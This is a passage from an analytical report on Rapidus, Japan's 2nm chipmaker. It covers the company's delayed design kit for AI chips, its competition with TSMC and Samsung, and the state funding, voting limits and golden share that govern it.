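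Rapidus confirmed the delay to Reuters the same day. Its spokesperson described the original plan differently, as a single kit to meet every customer's needs, according to 凤凰网科技's *日本“全村希望” Rapidus宣布推迟尖端芯片生产* (2026). In both accounts, Rapidus had hoped to serve all its customers at once and now plans to do so in stages.

The company blames rising expectations. An executive told Nikkei that "customer demands continue to grow", and the spokesperson said AI was advancing so quickly that chip designers kept raising their technical requirements. This is believable but can't be the whole explanation, because TSMC and Samsung face the same rising requirements and are already making 2nm chips. As recently as April, METI had reported that nothing in the market or in competitors' progress required a change of plan.

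FACTA had offered a less flattering explanation on 15 November, reporting that kit development was far behind and that this made Rapidus's position worse than the reports about SRAM and yield suggested. The December announcement showed that FACTA was right about the high-performance kit, though the standard kit could still arrive on time. The two explanations may describe the same problem. AI processors need a lot of fast on-chip memory, and Nikkei found that Rapidus is behind on it. If customers want more than Rapidus's transistors and memory can yet deliver, the company can truthfully say that their demands have grown.

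Starting with simpler chips is sensible. TSMC also offers different kits for different uses and starts with the products that are easier to make, according to 环球网. Smaller chips suit a new factory because defects ruin a smaller share of them. But the large orders will probably be for AI data centres, and carmakers need 2nm chips less urgently.

The official milestones are a design kit in the second half of fiscal 2026 and the start of 2nm mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027. Neither milestone distinguishes between the two kinds of chip, so Rapidus could meet both without making any chips for AI data centres.

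Even the new date for AI chips looks optimistic. If Rapidus delivers the high-performance kit in January 2028 and a customer takes a year to design a large processor with it, the first test chips would be ready around the start of March 2029, at 50 days per wafer. That is only weeks before fiscal 2028 ends, which would leave no time to correct mistakes. The customer could start earlier with the preliminary kit but might have to redo some of the work. Full-scale production of AI chips in fiscal 2029 seems more likely.

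### Choosing a factory now

TSMC has been making 2nm chips for Apple in stable volume since the summer of 2026, according to Nikkei. If Rapidus keeps to its new schedule, its standard chips will follow 14 to 21 months later and its AI chips at least 20 months later.

Samsung is also producing 2nm chips, but it has had more trouble with yield. According to TrendForce, industry sources put its yield at 55 to 60% in November 2025, and its target was 70% by the end of that year. Samsung had postponed its 1.4nm process from 2027 to 2029 to concentrate on improving the 2nm yield. Rapidus could benefit if some customers want an alternative to both companies. But it may also struggle with 2nm, since Samsung found it difficult despite having far more experience of making advanced chips.

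A company that wants to make a data-centre AI chip can't sensibly rely on Rapidus today, because it would have to wait at least a year for the high-performance design kit. Customers of TSMC and Samsung can design their chips now. If Rapidus's faster production saves 70 days on each round of wafers, a customer would need about six rounds to make up for a 13-month wait. Starting at TSMC and switching to Rapidus later is also expensive, because engineers have to lay out the chip again for the new factory's kit.

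The choice is more open for a company that makes chips for robots or cameras, which may not get much attention from TSMC. It could have the standard kit within months, order a test chip from Rapidus in 2027, and decide how many chips to order after seeing the results. Oyama, a chip analyst who runs the Japanese consultancy Grossberg, told Nikkei that the delay matters less than whether Rapidus can eventually mass-produce chips at a yield that satisfies its customers.

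Some AI companies may skip Rapidus's 2nm process and wait for the next one. Rapidus plans to begin mass production at 1.4nm around 2029, the same year as Samsung. Its chief technology officer, Kazunari Ishimaru, wants the company to be only about six months behind TSMC at 1nm. To do that, Rapidus would have to develop the 1.4nm process while still finishing the 2nm kit for AI chips.

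## How the state pays for Rapidus and controls it

Rapidus has to pay for its 1.4nm process before its 2nm chips earn much money. In November 2025 it estimated its total investment at ¥7 trillion, up from roughly ¥5 trillion earlier, according to Kyodo News' *Japanese government to invest 100 bil. yen in chipmaker Rapidus* (2025). Just over ¥4 trillion of that is for 2nm, including about ¥2.6 trillion for research and ¥1.6 trillion for production equipment, according to METI's summary of the business plan. Later generations would need at least another ¥3 trillion.

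The state has provided nearly all of Rapidus's money so far, through two public agencies. NEDO pays for research, and the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) buys shares.

### Research money and shares

NEDO commissions the research and pays for it, so the money is not a loan. METI approves a plan and a budget for each fiscal year after outside experts review the previous year's work. In April 2026 it approved ¥631.5 billion, with ¥514.1 billion for making chips and ¥117.4 billion for packaging them. In return, according to METI's account of the decision, Rapidus is supposed to release its design kit and meet a target for defects per unit area of wafer by March 2027. The account doesn't give a figure for the target.

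The government needed a change in the law to buy shares in Rapidus. In 2025 parliament revised the 1970 Act on Facilitation of Information Processing to let it invest in companies like Rapidus through IPA. The minister first designates a type of chip, then invites applications, consults advisers and selects a company. METI took applications for a month from 3 September 2025 and selected Rapidus on 21 November.

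Besides buying shares in a selected company, IPA can guarantee the company's debts, subsidise its interest payments and make subordinated loans, which the company repays only after its other debts, according to METI. The company also gets tax breaks when it raises capital. In exchange, it reports to METI regularly and needs the minister's approval to change its plan.

| Fiscal year | NEDO research support (upper limit) | Shares bought by IPA | Shares bought by companies |
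|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | ¥70bn | – | ¥7.3bn |
| 2023 | ¥260bn | – | – |
| 2024 | ¥590bn | – | – |
| 2025 | ¥802.5bn | ¥100bn | ¥167.6bn |
| 2026 | ¥631.5bn | ¥150bn | – |
| **Total** | **¥2,354bn** | **¥250bn** | **¥174.9bn** |
| 2027 (planned) | about ¥300bn | ¥150bn | No annual figure |
| 2028 (planned) | Undecided | ¥150bn | No annual figure |
| 2029 (planned) | Undecided | ¥100bn | No annual figure |

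The research support and the shares add up to ¥2.604 trillion. In June 2026, the broadcaster NHK also put the total at ¥2.6 trillion, according to TechNews. The state may have paid out somewhat less, because the research figures are upper limits.

The ¥300 billion planned for research in fiscal 2027 would bring the total to ¥2.9 trillion. METI also wants IPA to buy another ¥400 billion of shares by fiscal 2029, which would raise the total to ¥3.3 trillion. The share plan became public on 19 October 2026 at a subcommittee of the Fiscal System Council, which advises the finance minister, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026). METI has requested the first ¥150 billion from the fiscal investment and loan programme, Newsweek Japan reports. Japan uses this programme for investments it expects to earn a return and accounts for them separately from ordinary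 spending.

According to TrendForce, the government also plans to exchange factory buildings and equipment it has already paid for, worth several hundred billion yen, for Rapidus shares. The exchange would increase the state's stake but give Rapidus no new cash, so adding its value to the ¥3.3 trillion would count the same money twice.

### What the companies have put in

In February 2026, 32 companies, including all eight founding companies, invested ¥167.6 billion in Rapidus. The new investors include Honda, Canon, Fujitsu and several banks. The list published by Rapidus (2026) also includes IBM Japan, so IBM, which licenses technology to Rapidus, now has a stake in it through a subsidiary. With the founding capital, companies have put in ¥174.9 billion, about one yen for every fifteen from the state.

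METI had expected ¥130 billion from companies in this round. Akazawa said the higher figure showed growing expectations in the private sector, according to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026). But the average investment was about ¥5 billion, a small sum for companies like Toyota and Sony, and the government had lobbied companies directly to invest. The 32 investors also include the Development Bank of Japan, which Rapidus labels as government-affiliated.

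Some of the investors also do business with Rapidus. Dai Nippon Printing is a subcontractor on its NEDO research, and Seiko Epson's plant houses Rapidus's packaging line. A supplier can earn back a small investment through orders even if the shares never pay off. 横山 still lists winning the full confidence of private investors as one of Rapidus's unsolved problems.

### Sixty per cent of the capital, 11.5% of the votes

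Reports that the state owns 60% of Rapidus refer to the state's share of the company's capital. After IPA's second purchase, Rapidus had ¥424.95 billion in paid-in capital, according to Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026). IPA's ¥250 billion is 59% of that.

| | IPA | Private shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Paid-in capital | 59% | 41% |
| Votes in normal times | 11.5% | 88.5% |
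| Votes if all IPA's shares gain them | About 59% | About 41% |

In normal times, IPA's share of the votes can be at most one percentage point higher than that of the largest private shareholder. IPA has 11.5% of the votes, so the largest private shareholder probably has about 10.5%. Most of IPA's shares carry no votes. Its voting shares cost just over ¥20 billion, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japan Semiconductor Consortium Rapidus*, which retells a Nikkei report. That is consistent with IPA's share of the votes. If every share cost the same and the companies held ¥174.9 billion of voting shares, IPA would need about ¥22.7 billion of them to have 11.5% of the votes.

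METI's Industrial Structure Council, the advisory body that reviewed the business plan in 2025, recommended the limit. It wanted Rapidus's managers to be able to decide quickly, and it worried that if the state had too many votes, politics and diplomacy could deter customers and lenders. That concern is reasonable because Rapidus hopes to sell mainly to American companies.

IPA's other shares can gain votes if Rapidus is likely to become insolvent despite attempts to fix its business, or if its main executives cannot work for a long time. They can also gain votes if the company falsifies its accounts, breaks the law, seriously breaches a contract or lies to the government. Even then, IPA has to consult Rapidus first and can take the votes only if it sees no real prospect of improvement.

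A missed deadline is not on the list, so Rapidus could start making AI chips years late and IPA would still have 11.5% of the votes, as long as the company could pay its bills and reported its problems honestly. The rule on false reports gives Koike a strong reason to be frank with METI about SRAM and yield, even if the public learns very little.

With 59% of the votes, IPA could elect directors on its own, but the most important shareholder decisions need two-thirds. The council wanted IPA to have two-thirds in a crisis, or as close to that as its shares allow. If IPA buys another ¥400 billion of shares and companies buy none, IPA's maximum share of the votes rises to about 79%. If companies bring their total investment to ¥1 trillion, as Rapidus hopes, it falls to about 39%. Both figures exclude any shares the state receives for buildings and equipment.

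### What the golden share can block

One of IPA's shares is a golden share, which lets it veto certain decisions however few votes it has. METI planned to make this a condition of investing, according to TrendForce's *Japan Reportedly Demands Golden Share in Rapidus* (2025). METI's conditions for the investment list 13 kinds of decision that IPA can block. The most important are:

- dissolving the company, merging it or selling a major part of the business;
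- issuing new shares or approving a transfer of existing ones;
- appointing or dismissing directors;
- selling core technology, or signing contracts about it that could seriously affect the business.

The veto over directors applies only while a private shareholder, alone or with partners, has at least 5% of the votes. It probably applies now, since the largest private shareholder seems to have about 10.5%. IPA has agreed that the veto won't cover ordinary stock options for staff, so that Rapidus can recruit quickly.

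The golden share protects well against a foreign takeover or the loss of state-funded technology. It is much less useful for getting the factory to work, because it only lets IPA veto decisions. IPA also has a separate power to settle disputes among shareholders, after consulting them, over directors, new shares or the changes needed for a stock listing.

The government has more influence through the budget. Parliament must approve the money for each investment or guarantee, and IPA is then supposed to check Rapidus's progress again before providing it. The council also asked METI and IPA to report to its chip subcommittee at least every three months on transistor performance, yield, the design kit, customers and finances. If problems are serious enough, METI and IPA can consider ending support.

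METI could also object to the later date for AI chips. The official milestones do not cover these chips, but the approved plan does, and Rapidus needs permission to change the plan.

### How Rapidus is supposed to pay its own way

Rapidus hopes to raise about ¥3 trillion privately, around ¥1 trillion by selling shares and at least ¥2 trillion through loans. If the ¥1 trillion includes money already invested, the company has raised about 17% of it.

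Rapidus needs the extra ¥400 billion from IPA before it can borrow the roughly ¥2 trillion it wants from commercial banks, according to 권 (2026) in *日정부, 라피더스에 2029년까지 2.1조원 추가 출자 검토*, which cites the Yomiuri newspaper. Banks want a company to have plenty of capital from shareholders before they lend, because shareholders take the first losses.

METI also plans for the state to guarantee some of the loans. If Rapidus could not repay a guaranteed loan, the state would cover the bank's loss up to the guaranteed amount. These loans would count as private financing, but taxpayers would carry much of the risk. METI has not yet settled the amounts with investors and banks.

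The business plan has four financial targets:

| Target | Fiscal year | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Positive operating cash flow | About 2029 | Sales bring in more cash than running the business uses |
| Operating profit | About 2030 | Sales also cover the wear and ageing of equipment |
| Positive free cash flow | About 2031 | Cash from sales also pays for new equipment |
| Stock market listing | About 2031 | The public can buy shares, and IPA can sell its own more easily |

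The delay to AI chips threatens all four, because Rapidus needs large orders to fill its factory. At ¥3 million a wafer, the bottom of Jiji's price range for TSMC, 6,000 wafers a month would bring in ¥216 billion a year and 25,000 would bring in ¥900 billion. Rapidus would lose ¥684 billion in sales for each year it sold 6,000 a month instead of 25,000, about four times what the 32 companies invested. Chips for cars and robots could make up some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

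If full-scale production of AI chips begins only in fiscal 2029, operating cash flow is more likely to turn positive in fiscal 2030 than in 2029, and an operating profit would probably come later too. Positive free cash flow would be harder to achieve, because Rapidus would be buying equipment for 1.4nm chips at the same time. Rapidus could still list in fiscal 2031, since companies can list before they make a profit. But investors would have only about a year of full-scale AI chip sales to judge it by, which would probably lower the price they would pay for shares.

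A delay in sales could affect the bank loans first. Rapidus needs them before the large orders arrive, and a bank that expects sales to come a year or more late will want a larger guarantee or more capital from the state.

When the Industrial Structure Council reviewed the plan, it tested what would happen if yields improved slowly, production started late, prices fell or customers left. In each case Rapidus would need more money, but the council still expected it to begin production in the late 2020s and eventually make a profit, provided that the government and private investors covered the shortfall. The council did not publish the size of the shortfall. The test is less reassuring than it sounds because a delay would also make that money harder to raise.

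IPA pays the same price per share as private investors and gets equivalent financial terms. It could recover its ¥250 billion if Rapidus listed at the price IPA paid. Recovering the full ¥2.6 trillion is much less likely. IPA's 59% stake would be worth that much only if Rapidus were worth about ¥4.4 trillion, and more if new private investors diluted the stake. The government may therefore have to justify most of the research money by its benefits to security and industry.

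### The dispute over the spending

Takero Doi, an economist at Keio University, told Nikkei that joint public and private investment often leads to irresponsible management. He wants the government to make clear which side is in charge. The state has committed about 94% of the money so far but has 11.5% of the votes, so each side could blame the other for a failure. Minoru Shimamoto of Hitotsubashi University is less worried about the structure. He said the government cannot control every part of a company even when it takes the lead, and that the outcome will depend on Rapidus's own decisions.

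A government official made a similar complaint to Okasaka and Nussey, saying that the result would not be known for ten years and that "no one will be able to take responsibility". The official compared Rapidus to the Cool Japan Fund, a government-backed investor that has recorded losses.

METI mainly responds that it pays in stages and checks progress with outside experts. In April 2026 it reported that Rapidus's balance sheet, earnings and cash position matched the plan. It also pointed to benefits for Hokkaido, where 51 chip-related companies had decided to open offices or other sites in and around Chitose. Rapidus employed about 950 people on the island, including temporary staff, and more than 2,200 people a day worked on building the plant. The region benefits, but the gains are small for ¥2.6 trillion, and the construction jobs will end.

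Paying in stages protects taxpayers only if the government is willing to stop paying. Akazawa said in February that the project "cannot afford to fail", and in June he called it "a national undertaking that must succeed", according to Argus Media's *Japan adds funding for Rapidus semiconductor project* (2026). Such statements may reassure banks and customers, but they also suggest to Rapidus that the state will pay for a delay, so Doi's concern is well founded. The government has defined when it can take more voting rights, but it has not said publicly what failure would make it end the funding.

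One magazine, FACTA, predicted in its November 2026 issue that the Chitose site would end up as a TSMC factory, and said later that month that this was becoming more realistic. Rapidus could not sell the factory to TSMC without the state's agreement, because IPA can use its golden share to block the sale of a major part of the business.
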